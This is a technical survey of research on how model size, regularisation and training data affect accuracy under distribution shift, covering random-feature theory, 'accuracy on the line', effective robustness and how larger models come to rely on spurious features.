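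Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, asked whether extra parameters help or hurt when the inputs shift. Their model has a random, frozen first layer and a trained last layer, like the simplest model in Belkin and colleagues' double-descent experiments. The inputs are normally distributed, and the label is a linear function of them plus noise. The function's coefficients are random and have the same typical size in every direction.

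A direction here is a combination of inputs. Any set of inputs can be rewritten as uncorrelated directions, which are strong if they vary a lot in training and weak if they vary very little. In the electricity example, temperature is a strong direction and humidity is a weak one.

Tripuraneni and colleagues started with plain linear regression with $d$ inputs, $n>d+1$ examples and no penalty. The excess error on the target data is

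$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d-1}\times\frac1d\sum_i\frac{t_i}{v_i}$$

The first fraction is the noise amplification behind double descent. The shift multiplies it by the average ratio of target variance to training variance. For the electricity company's expansion to the coast, that average is 50.5, and the formula gives 1.04. The table's value is slightly lower, at 1.01, because the formula also averages over random draws of the training inputs.

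A shift is "hard" if it moves variance from directions where the training inputs vary a lot to directions where they vary little, and "easy" if it does the reverse. Suppose the training variance is 2 in a third of the directions and 0.5 in the rest. A hard shift that changes these variances to 1/3 and 4/3 multiplies the error by 1.83, while an easy shift to 8/3 and 1/6 cuts the error by a third. Both shifts leave the total variance unchanged.

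For the random-feature model, the researchers derived exact formulas for bias and variance in the limit where the numbers of inputs, examples and random features grow in proportion. In a direction with training variance $v$, the share of the true coefficient that the average model fails to learn is

$$\frac{d/x}{d/x+nv}$$

This has the same form as the bias of ridge regression, with $d/x$ in place of $\lambda$. The quantity $x$ grows with the number of random features, $p$, until $p$ reaches $n$, and then stays constant if there is no explicit penalty. Adding features therefore acts like lowering the ridge penalty. The unlearned share falls in every direction, so bias falls or stays level no matter how the target distribution weights the directions.

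The model's implied penalty never reaches zero, because a nonlinear first layer acts as a regulariser. With the common ReLU function (which replaces negative values with zero) and inputs of average variance 1, $d/x$ is at least 0.36 times the number of inputs. An infinitely wide model therefore behaves like ridge regression with a moderate penalty.

Beyond the interpolation threshold at $p=n$, with no explicit penalty, the variance on any target distribution has the form

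$$V_\infty+A\,\frac{n}{p-n}$$

where $V_\infty$ and $A$ depend on the target distribution but not on $p$. The fraction is 10 when $p=1.1n$, 1 when $p=2n$ and 0.1 when $p=11n$. A hard shift makes $A$ larger, so it raises the error most near the threshold. Adding features then shrinks both the OOD error and the gap between OOD and ID error. Neither usually falls to zero, because $V_\infty$ and part of the bias remain. Simulations with 512 inputs agreed well with the formulas.

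These results apply to models past the threshold. Below it, adding parameters can raise the error on shifted data, just as it can on data like the training data.

For models of moderate size, OOD error depends on how the penalty is tuned. Tripuraneni and colleagues tested this with half as many inputs as examples and a noise variance of 1. When they tuned the penalty on the target distribution, OOD error fell steadily as they added features. When they tuned it on the training distribution and the shift was hard, OOD error rose over a range of sizes before falling, and the peak was not at the interpolation threshold. Mei and Montanari had earlier found that tuning makes error on unshifted data fall steadily with size, so a developer watching only ID error might miss the OOD peak.

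Below the threshold, the best penalty for a hard shift was much larger than the best ID penalty. The two were equal when there were about twice as many features as examples, which the researchers could not explain. They converged again as the number of features went to infinity, and in that limit the best total penalty depends only on the noise. This fits the electricity example, where one penalty would be best everywhere if the coefficients were equal in size. The theory assumes coefficients of equal typical size, so it leaves out the main reason the best ID and OOD penalties differ in that example.

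### Shifts that help and shifts that hurt

In *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024) studied linear models that fit noisy training labels exactly. They assumed Bartlett and colleagues' conditions for benign overfitting on in-distribution data, where the inputs vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along very many others. They call a shift beneficial if excess error is lower on the target data than on the training distribution, and malignant if it is higher.

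Suppose there are $k$ strong directions. Let $R$ be the effective number of weak directions, which equals their actual number if they all have the same variance. The shift multiplies the variance of the strong directions by $\alpha$ and that of the weak ones by $\beta$ (here a multiplier, not a coefficient). Most of the excess error is variance, which is, up to constant factors,

$$V_{\text{ID}}\approx\frac kn+\frac nR,\qquad V_{\text{OOD}}\approx\alpha\,\frac kn+\beta\,\frac nR$$

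The term $k/n$ is the usual error from estimating $k$ coefficients with $n$ examples. The term $n/R$ is the error from noise stored in the weak directions, and it shrinks as the number of weak directions grows.

A shift is malignant if it raises the input variance in both the strong and weak directions, and beneficial if it lowers both. If one rises and the other falls, the outcome depends on the degree of overparameterisation. One simulation used 60 examples and 10 strong directions, with a shift that doubled the variance in the strong directions and cut it to a tenth in the weak ones. With 100 weak directions, the formula gives an in-distribution variance of 0.77 and an out-of-distribution variance of 0.39, so the shift is beneficial. With 6,000 weak directions, the values are 0.18 and 0.33, so the same shift is malignant. The switch comes at about 324 weak directions.

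The larger model still has the lower OOD error, 0.33 compared with 0.39. The shift becomes malignant because ID error falls much more than OOD error. The gap between the two can therefore grow even when both errors fall, so the gap alone is a poor guide to choosing a model's size.

Adding weak directions protects only against shifts in weak directions. As $R$ grows, $\beta n/R$ shrinks toward zero, but $\alpha k/n$ does not change. If the target data vary more along the strong directions, only more training examples reduce the $\alpha k/n$ part of the error.

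A shift can also help if the training inputs vary more than the target inputs, because varied inputs make the coefficients easier to estimate. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) calls one such case a "free-lunch" covariate shift. In this case, the source inputs have larger variances than the target inputs by the same factor in every direction, and a model that transfers from the source has a lower excess error than it would without the shift.

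Mallinar and colleagues tested their classification on real images, using linear models that separated two groups of CIFAR-10 classes. Blurring the test images, which removes variance, made the models more accurate than they were on clean images. Adding noise, which increases variance in the weak directions, made them less accurate. Combining blur and noise lowers the strong variances and raises the weak ones. As predicted, the combination raised accuracy when the models were heavily overparameterised and lowered it when they were only mildly overparameterised.

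They also trained three-layer ReLU networks on synthetic data. When each input had more dimensions than there were training examples, the networks followed the linear theory. With fewer dimensions than examples, both kinds of shift gave higher error than the ID data, though the "malignant" shifts were still worse than the "beneficial" ones. Network width did not change these patterns.

ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 behaved like the networks with low-dimensional inputs. The dataset has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so it has many more examples than input dimensions. Adding parameters to an image classifier is therefore different from adding weak input directions to a linear model, and results from the linear model do not prove much about image classifiers.

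### Benign overfitting after a shift

In the three-feature example, benign overfitting did harm once the inputs changed. Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proved that the same can happen in a ReLU random-feature model that interpolates its training data. They shift each input $x$ to $x+\delta$, where $\delta$ is random, independent of $x$ and comparable to it in size. The true function stays the same. As the number of examples grows, ID excess error goes to zero, but OOD excess error stays above a constant multiple of

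$$\sigma^2\tau\left(\frac dp+s\right)$$

Here $\tau$ limits the strength of the shift, $d$ is the number of inputs, $p$ is the number of random features, and $s$ is the share of the total input variance in weak directions. The shift adds variation in those directions, so the noise the model fitted there affects its predictions.

More features reduce the $d/p$ term. If nearly all of the input variance is in weak directions, $s$ is close to 1. Going from as many features as inputs to ten times as many then lowers the bracket from 2 to 1.1, and adding more can't bring it below 1. A model that is already large enough to perform well ID may therefore still improve OOD as it grows, with diminishing returns.

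Averaging the predictions of several independently trained models has a similar effect. In Hao and colleagues' simulations, with 40 training examples and 40 inputs, OOD loss was high even where ID loss was low. Larger models and averaging both reduced OOD loss, but averaging added little once the individual models were large, because it removes the variance caused by each model's random first layer, and that variance is already small in a very wide model.

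Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* that overfitting remains benign on shifted data under certain conditions. The training data must meet the usual in-distribution conditions, and shifts along the strong directions must stay within a constant factor. Variation along the weak directions can follow any pattern, as long as its total is not much greater than in training. The excess error then shrinks with more data at the same rate as on in-distribution data.

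This does not contradict Hao and colleagues' result that excess OOD error does not vanish. In their setting, the combined shift across the weak directions is large enough to expose the stored noise, and Tang and colleagues' condition limits that combined shift.

When the target data vary a lot in the weak directions, ridge regression does badly with any penalty. Take 10,000 examples, a noise variance of 1, and one strong direction with a variance and a coefficient of 1. Add 100 weak directions with a variance of 0.01 and no effect on the label. In the target data, all 101 directions have a variance of 1. The ridge formula gives these excess errors:

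| Penalty λ | From the strong direction | From the 100 weak directions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.25 |

A small penalty leaves noise in the weak coefficients, and a large one shrinks the strong coefficient that the model needs. The best compromise, a penalty of about 1,000, still gives an error of 0.017. If the weak directions did not vary in the target data, a penalty of 100 would give an error of 0.0002.

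Tang and colleagues proved that in a family of cases like this one, the error of ridge regression shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt n$, whatever the penalty. Principal component regression, which estimates the strong directions from the data and ignores the rest, achieves a rate of $1/n$. In the example, a model given the strong direction would have an error of 0.0001, and estimating the direction adds to that.

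Reducing capacity improves OOD performance here only because the weak directions have no effect on the label. On the coast in the electricity example, ignoring humidity would give an error of 0.26, about the same as using the best ridge penalty. If the humidity coefficient were 2 instead of 0.5, ignoring humidity would give an error of 4.01, compared with 1.01 for unpenalized least squares. The training data may contain little evidence about which situation applies, because the training inputs hardly vary along a weak direction.

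### What breaks the guarantees

The finding that extra random features do not increase bias depends on the scale of the inputs and on the first layer's nonlinear function. Tripuraneni and colleagues found an exception with the function $z\,e^{-z^2}$, which is steeper for small inputs than for large ones. When the input variance was 1 in training and 0.25 in testing, the first layer's linear response was about 2.8 times as strong on the test data. The model overestimated the signal, and with a fixed penalty its error rose as the researchers added features. Tuning the penalty on the target distribution removed the rise. This failure cannot happen with ReLU when the inputs are centred on zero, because ReLU's average slope is then one half at every scale.

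Noisy labels can reverse the ranking of shifts. With ReLU and inputs of average variance 1, label noise with variance above 0.36 can make an "easy" shift produce a larger error than a "hard" one. A well-tuned penalty again prevented this in the researchers' calculations. Many real shifts are neither easy nor hard by this definition, because they raise the variance in some strong directions and lower it in others. The ranking of two such shifts can reverse as the model grows.

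Hao and colleagues' result requires a shift that is independent of the training inputs and their noise. An attacker who changes each input after studying the model breaks this condition, because the trained weights store that noise and the attacker can target it. Hao and Zhang had earlier shown that overparameterisation makes models more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Extra capacity can therefore reduce the loss of accuracy on data from a new camera or hospital while making attacks more damaging.

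All of these guarantees also require the relation between input and label to stay the same. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (2025) studies linear regression in which the inputs vary much more along one direction than along the others. If the label depends on this direction differently in the test data, and the variation along it is large enough, catastrophic overfitting is unavoidable, and the error comes from the same direction that had made overfitting harmless.

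The theory also does not fully match measurements on deep networks. In the models of Hao and colleagues and Mallinar and colleagues, the shift raises error mainly by increasing variance, which extra capacity can reduce. Yang and colleagues also found that deeper networks did better on CIFAR-10-C, but most of the added error there was bias, which does not fit the explanation based on variance.

The random-feature models never train their first layer, so they cannot learn new features as they get larger. They therefore don't show whether a larger network would use its capacity to learn a core feature or to rely more on a spurious one.

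## Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on unfamiliar data?

If ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy, developers can ignore the shift when they balance underfitting against overfitting, because the model size, penalty and training time with the best ID accuracy would also have the best OOD accuracy, and ordinary validation would find them. Theory does not guarantee this. In the electricity example, the best penalty on the coast was five times the best penalty at home. Classical bounds for a change of distribution help little, because they only limit the gap between a model's ID and OOD accuracy to some measure of the distance between the distributions. If that distance is 0.2, a model with 80% ID accuracy could have any OOD accuracy from 60% to 100%.

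### A line through thousands of models

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) measured how closely accuracy on unfamiliar data is related to accuracy on familiar data. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours, random forests and logistic regression to convolutional networks and vision transformers. For each pair of datasets, they trained many models on the first, then tested them on held-out examples from the first (in-distribution, or ID) and on the second (out-of-distribution, or OOD). They plotted each model as a dot, with ID accuracy on one axis and OOD accuracy on the other.

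For most pairs, the dots fell close to a straight line after the researchers rescaled both axes with the probit function. This function converts an accuracy to the value that a standard normal variable has that probability of falling below, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. It stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point of accuracy is harder to gain. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

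| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, collected by a similar procedure | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from ImageNet photos | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with added fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | Recht and colleagues' new test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
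| Rendered objects (estimating pose) | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

The last fit is much looser than the others. Even the tight fits don't follow the diagonal, where the two accuracies would be equal. Models usually lose accuracy on the new data, and their in-distribution (ID) accuracy predicts how much.

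Miller and colleagues also varied the settings that control the balance between underfitting and overfitting. Changes to model size, regularisation and the optimiser moved CIFAR-10 models along the line for CIFAR-10.2 but not off it. The same happened when they tested each network after every epoch, and when they trained on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the images. R² was 0.99 in each case, and they found the same result on four other pairs of datasets. On these shifts, the model with the best ID accuracy also has about the best OOD accuracy. However, a high R² across models that range from poor to excellent is weaker evidence about the best few, whose order can still differ between ID and OOD accuracy.

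### Effective robustness

Effective robustness is how far a model's out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy exceeds the accuracy predicted from its in-distribution (ID) accuracy. The prediction uses a line fitted to models trained only on ID data. Suppose that line has a slope of 0.7 on the probit scale and passes through zero. A model with 90% ID accuracy is at 1.28 on that scale, so its predicted OOD value is 0.7 × 1.28 = 0.90, or 81.5% accuracy. For a model with 95% ID accuracy, the prediction is 87.5%. If another model has 90% ID accuracy and 86% OOD accuracy, its effective robustness is 86 − 81.5 = 4.5 percentage points.

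In Miller and colleagues' experiments, tuning size, regularisation or training time raised OOD accuracy without adding effective robustness. Pretraining on other data sometimes added it. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned were more accurate on both the in-distribution and OOD test sets, but on CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images they fell on the same line as networks without pretraining. On the wildlife photos they followed a different line, and the strength of the weight penalty in fine-tuning also affected the relation. Miller and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on ImageNet helps with a new camera position because ImageNet shows animals and objects from many viewpoints, but doesn't help with satellite images because they are all taken from directly overhead.

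When ImageNet models were tested on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning, with their predictions restricted to the relevant classes, they lay on a line closer to the diagonal. Part of the usual drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from fitting the CIFAR-10 training data in particular. The rest is probably because the new images are harder for current models.

### Does varied training data explain robustness?

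CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns from images paired with captions, became known for its robustness. In 2022, Fang and colleagues tested whether this came from the captions, the training objective or the data. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports that they found differences in the training distribution played the key role. It also reports that mixing several data sources gives a level of effective robustness between those of the separate sources.

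Training on varied data may improve accuracy on unfamiliar data by teaching a model features that remain useful under many conditions. The varied data may also include images like the test images, which would make the test data less unfamiliar than they seem. *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (2023) raises this second possibility for models that reconstruct medical scans.

Later experiments with CLIP support both explanations. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained one CLIP model on natural photographs and another on renditions, such as drawings, all taken from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images. The choice of training images changed effective robustness on test sets of sketches and artistic renditions, but barely affected it on natural photographs. On the sketches and renditions, the model trained on photographs was much closer to an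 ordinary ImageNet model than the one trained on renditions was. Much of CLIP's advantage on these two test sets may therefore come from having seen such pictures in training.

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) varied the number of visual styles in the training data. More styles improved accuracy on classes the model had not seen in the test style, which suggests that variety itself helps. These models still did worse than one that had seen similar images. When the training data left out the test style entirely, accuracy was 34% on paintings, 30% on sketches and 5% on rough line drawings.

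If the training data decide effective robustness, choosing a better model size or stopping point cannot replace data that cover the right conditions.

### Does size add robustness of its own?

Larger models are often more accurate on out-of-distribution data, but they are usually more accurate on in-distribution data too. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two effects in *CNS-Bench*. They used an image generator to make pictures of 100 ImageNet classes, then applied 14 changes, such as snow, fog and a cartoon style, at five increasing strengths. They tested more than 40 classifiers on about 192,000 images.

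Within DeiT3, a family of vision transformers, larger models generally lost less accuracy. The smallest fell from 92% on the unaltered images to 77% at the strongest alteration, and the largest fell from 92% to 81%. With ID accuracy held fixed, the researchers found a correlation of −0.358 between size and OOD accuracy for this family, so they concluded that better ID accuracy, rather than the extra parameters, explains the gain.

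The evidence for this is limited. The family has only five sizes, and all five scored 91% or 92% on the unaltered generated images. That one-point difference is unlikely to explain a gain of four points at the strongest setting, so the study does not establish whether size itself adds robustness.

Dünkel and colleagues found a large effect of pretraining. For transformers of one size, they compared the error added by changes to the images with the error the same changes added to AlexNet, an older network. The ratio of the first to the second was 0.926 after ordinary supervised training on ImageNet, 0.722 after supervised pretraining on a larger set, and 0.636 after pretraining on ImageNet without labels, followed by fine-tuning.

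### When the line breaks

Gaussian noise is one of the corruptions that fit the line worst. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise of equal variance to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, so that it was strong where the images vary a lot and weak elsewhere, R² rose to 0.93.

This agrees with the theory of covariate shift, because noise of equal size in every direction mainly affects the directions in which the data vary least. Miller and colleagues studied a simple Gaussian model in which ID and OOD accuracy fall on a nearly straight line under other shifts. They found that this kind of noise breaks the line and that ridge regularisation then gives effective robustness. The balance between underfitting and overfitting can therefore affect OOD accuracy beyond its effect on ID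 accuracy.

The failure was worse on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from breast cancer patients. The task is to classify whether a small patch contains tumour, and the OOD images come from a hospital not in the training data. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Strong data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) reduced it, but pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the link between ID and OOD accuracy.

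Models with the same in-distribution (ID) accuracy can differ widely in accuracy on unfamiliar data, forming a vertical line when the second is plotted against the first. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues named the cause "underspecification". Several features in the training data may predict the label equally well, so many models reach the same ID accuracy, and neither the training objective nor ID validation favours the ones whose features also work elsewhere. Even the random seed can decide which features a model uses. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues found that copies of the language model BERT trained with different seeds were about equally accurate on a standard inference test but varied widely on a test designed to expose shortcuts.

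*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) describes other patterns that Wenzel and colleagues found in a large study of fine-tuned models. After a severe shift, the dots can form a flat line near the bottom of the plot, because every model fails on the new data whatever its ID accuracy. On other datasets the dots scatter with no clear trend. Wenzel and colleagues did not find a falling line, where better ID accuracy goes with worse OOD accuracy, and they advised developers to concentrate on ID accuracy. They also thought that reducing a model's capacity was a poor way to seek better OOD accuracy.

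### When better ID accuracy means worse OOD accuracy

Models with lower error on in-distribution (ID) data can have higher error on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, even in a simple example. Suppose the label equals a core feature plus noise with a variance of 1. A spurious feature equals the label plus further noise, with a variance of 1 in training and 9 in the new data. A model that uses only the core feature has an expected squared error of 1 on both. With unlimited training data, linear regression on both features learns to average them, which lowers the ID error to 0.5 and raises the OOD error to 2.5. Teney and colleagues proved more generally that adding a spurious feature to a linear regression always lowers ID error, and raises OOD error if the feature changes enough.

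To look for the pattern in real data, they returned to Camelyon17. They took ten DenseNet-121 image networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different random seeds and froze all but the last layer. They retrained that layer from scratch for one to ten epochs, with ten seeds for each network, which gave 1,000 classifiers.

For almost every network, the classifiers with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy had lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. The number of epochs produced this pattern, and the retraining seed made little difference. But the ID accuracies covered only a narrow range, and for some networks the trend is visible only in an enlarged plot.

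To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues trained last layers in sets of 24 with an additional loss that makes them differ:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\sum_{x}\sum_{i<j}\nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h)$$

Here $h$ is the frozen network's description of image $x$, and $g_i$ is the score that classifier $i$ gives to its predicted class. The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each feature in $h$. The sum is large when two classifiers are sensitive to the same features, so minimising it pushes them towards different ones. With $\lambda=10$, this method produced 24,000 more classifiers, and the falling trend became obvious. For some networks, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a peak and then fell.

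After that peak, the model overfits to the training distribution, even though its accuracy on held-out ID images is still improving. Early stopping based on ID validation would therefore end training too late for the best accuracy on images from the new hospital.

Teney and colleagues concluded that earlier studies missed this pattern because of the models they chose. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the falling trends disappeared, leaving a vertical line like the one in Wenzel and colleagues' study. Networks trained from different seeds differ in overall OOD accuracy, which hides the trend within each one. Testing many architectures does not solve the problem, because different architectures often behave alike.

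Some studies also discard every model whose ID accuracy is below the maximum. Angarano and colleagues did this in a 2022 comparison, where they found that modern architectures do better than methods designed for unfamiliar domains. A method that gives up some ID accuracy for better OOD accuracy could not have won that comparison.

The researchers then tested five more datasets without the diversity method. They used standard training and several common variants, such as balancing the classes, and recorded both accuracies after every epoch for ten seeds.

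| Task | New data or measure | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sort abstracts of research papers into 172 categories | Another period | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | Clear trade-off |
| Detect toxic comments | Worst group | Trade-off after fine-tuning, very small when only the last layer is trained |
| Predict whether a patient returns to hospital | Another period | Mostly positive |
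| Classify yearbook portraits as male or female | Another period | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the best models |

The yearbook result supports the caution about a high R². Across all models, accuracy on familiar data is positively related to accuracy on unfamiliar data. The two conflict only among the most accurate models, which are the ones a developer would choose between.

Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common the falling pattern is. They also identify the epoch with the best OOD accuracy in hindsight, using labels that a developer would not have before deployment. The trade-off is not a fixed property of the task, since methods that build in knowledge about the tissue images have exceeded both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in these experiments. As with the link between cows and grass, more training data from the same source would probably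 not remove the trade-off.

### Noisy labels can reverse the relation

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that accuracy on unfamiliar data can fall as accuracy on familiar data rises, and that this depends directly on whether the models interpolate their training data. They used satellite images from the collection Miller and colleagues used, reduced to five labels, and added a spurious link between region and label that held for 90% of the training images. They also corrupted each label with probability 0.5. The out-of-distribution test images came from later years. They fine-tuned about 400 networks pretrained on ImageNet, varying depth, width, learning rate and weight penalty.

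Higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower out-of-distribution accuracy among networks that fitted every noisy label. The relation was positive among networks that fitted every clean label, and positive but weaker among those that did not fully fit the noisy labels because of early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller widths. The negative relation also required the spurious link between region and label.

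A positive relation means that ID accuracy was again a useful guide for choosing among the early-stopped networks, not that these networks were more accurate on the new images.

Sanyal and colleagues explain the reversal with a linear classifier that gives each input a score and predicts one class if the score is positive. Some features determine the true label and the rest are irrelevant "nuisance" features. The shift adds a random amount to each nuisance feature and leaves the others alone. Let $m$ be the number of nuisance features that the classifier uses, with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size. On average, the shift moves these features by at least $\gamma$ in the direction that lowers the score, averaging over features in proportion to their weights. Its spread in each feature is $\sigma$. If no positive score exceeds $C$, and $m\tau\gamma$ is at least $C$, then for any input with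 a positive score,

$$\Pr(\text{the prediction flips})\ge 1-e^{-\Gamma},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{m\,(\tau\gamma-C/m)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}$$

The proof compares the score with the total push of the shift. Each nuisance feature adds only a little, but the total grows in proportion to $m$, while its random variation grows only with $\sqrt m$. Suppose every nuisance weight is 0.1, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.25, and $C$ is 1. With 40 nuisance features, the average total push is exactly 1 and the bound gives no guarantee. With 50, at least 63% of predictions with a positive score flip, and with 60, at least 96% do.

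A model that fits wrong labels exactly has to store them in the nuisance features, so label noise gives those features weight. As in Hao and colleagues' random-feature model, the stored noise then raises error under the shift. It may do little harm on in-distribution data, since in the researchers' simulation the nuisance features average zero and their effects partly cancel.

More data can then increase OOD error. If 20% of labels are wrong, 300 examples contain about 60 wrong labels and 3,000 contain about 600. In the simulation, which had one useful feature and 299 nuisance features, training on larger noisy datasets made the classifier use more nuisance features and give them larger weights. ID accuracy rose because the classifier learned the useful feature better, but OOD accuracy fell. Without label noise, both accuracies rose with more data. Stronger regularisation raised both in the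 noisy case, but more data still lowered OOD accuracy at every strength tested.

The simulation is harsher than most deployments because the researchers constructed the shift after training, to push each nuisance feature against the sign of its learned weight. The reversal was strongest when the shift pointed directly against the weights, and the relation became more positive as the angle widened beyond about 45 degrees. A random direction among 299 features would usually be nearly perpendicular to the weights. The satellite images do not have this problem, because their shift comes from the passage of time, but few real datasets have labels as noisy as those in that experiment.

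### Straight lines that mislead

A straight line can also come from the choice of models or test data. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) predicted whether working adults in several US states and Puerto Rico earn more than $50,000 a year. They converted each person's record into text, used a language model to turn the text into a list of numbers, and trained classifiers on those numbers.

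Many of the classifiers collapsed and gave everyone the same answer. A collapsed classifier's accuracy is the share of people for whom that answer is right, so all classifiers that collapse to the same answer sit at a single point on the plot. If that point is at one end and the working models cluster at the other, R² can be high even if accuracy in one state doesn't predict accuracy in another among the working models. Mattioli and colleagues found that collapse can inflate the correlation in this way.

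In many popular benchmarks, accuracy on unfamiliar data rises linearly with accuracy on familiar data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this happens because the benchmarks contain no shift in spurious correlations that would harm a model. For example, a benchmark cannot reveal that a model relies on the background of an image if the background is still a useful clue in the test set. If they are right, these linear trends are weak evidence that spurious features are rare in deployment.

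Averages over a mixed test set can also hide a reversal. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches a test set for examples on which higher accuracy on familiar data no longer predicts higher accuracy on unfamiliar data. Such a search might find some by chance, so it matters that the examples in the subsets it found had something recognisable in common.

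MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes models that diagnosed illness from chest X-rays. Some of the models that performed best at one hospital performed worst on up to 75% of the patients at a second hospital, although their average accuracy there was high.

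## When does a larger model rely on misleading features?

Under covariate shift, adding parameters to a model that is already past the interpolation threshold usually lowers its error on the new data, but a spurious feature can reverse this effect. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers of increasing size. The larger ones made fewer mistakes on average but many more on the rare groups for which the spurious feature predicts the wrong label.

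They used Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The CelebA task is to tell whether a person's hair is blond. Gender is the spurious feature, because only about 1% of the training images show blond men.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a group as small as blond men has little effect on that average. The researchers upweighted the rare groups by dividing each example's loss by its group's share of the training set. This gave blond men the same total weight as non-blond women, who make up 44% of the images.

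For CelebA, they trained a ResNet10, a small image network, at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they took the output of a fixed pretrained network, passed it through a random layer of 1 to 10,000 features and trained only the last layer.

| | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Size with the lowest worst-group test error | Width 1 | 90 random features |
| Worst-group training error at that size | 12.4% | 17.7% |
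| Worst-group test error at that size | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Worst-group test error of models with zero training error | Over 60% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as the models grew, so a developer who looked only at average accuracy would have chosen the largest one. Without upweighting, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds at every model size. Making the models larger therefore cancelled the benefit of upweighting.

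### Memorising the exceptions

The large models fitted every training image of a blond man or of a waterbird on land, but did worst on these groups at test time. They had memorised those images by fitting details peculiar to each one. The small models show that the data contain patterns that work for all groups. A large model could learn these patterns and memorise only what they leave unexplained, so something in training must favour relying on the misleading features and memorising the exceptions.

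Sagawa and colleagues explain this by counting the examples a model must memorise under each solution. A small model cannot memorise much, so if it relies on the background, it gets the upweighted exceptions wrong and its training loss stays high. This pushes it towards the core feature. A large model can reach zero training error by using the spurious feature and memorising the exceptions, or by using the core feature and memorising the examples in which that feature is unclear. Memorising an example makes the weights larger, and training favours small weights, so the model ends up with the solution that requires less memorising.

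They tested this on 3,000 synthetic examples, 10% of which were exceptions. Each input held 100 noisy measurements of the label and 100 much cleaner measurements of the spurious attribute. The average of the label measurements has the wrong sign about 16% of the time, so a model that relies on it has to memorise roughly 480 examples. The average of the spurious measurements almost never has the wrong sign, so a model that relies on it has to memorise only the 300 exceptions.

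The results fit this count. A model too small to interpolate had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, and the error of the largest models levelled off at about 55%. When the researchers replaced the spurious measurements with pure noise, an overparameterised model had the lowest worst-group error.

They also proved a version for linear classifiers. Besides one core and one spurious feature, each input has a very large number of noise features, and a model can memorise an example by putting weight on its particular noise pattern. Let $n$ be the number of examples, $n_{\min}$ the number of exceptions and $\sigma^2$ the typical squared length of a noise pattern. Some classifier that ignores the core feature and fits all the data satisfies the bound on the left, and every classifier that ignores the spurious feature and fits all the data satisfies the one on the right:

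$$\lVert w\rVert^2\le a+b\,\frac{n_{\min}}{\sigma^2},\qquad \lVert w\rVert^2\ge c\,\frac{n}{\sigma^2}$$

The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive. When exceptions are rare enough, the classifier that uses the spurious feature has the smaller weights. With at least 2,000 ordinary examples for every exception and a clean enough spurious feature, a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, which is worse than guessing. A model trained with upweighting but without the noise features can have a worst-group error below one quarter.

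In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) isolated the role of memorisation by training a simple classifier on data in which the spurious feature matched the label 90% of the time and was easier to learn than the core feature. Without noise features, the model learned the spurious feature first, could not fit the exceptions with it, and moved to the core feature. It then classified all groups correctly. With noise features, it memorised the exceptions and the training loss reached zero, so training no longer pushed it towards the core feature.

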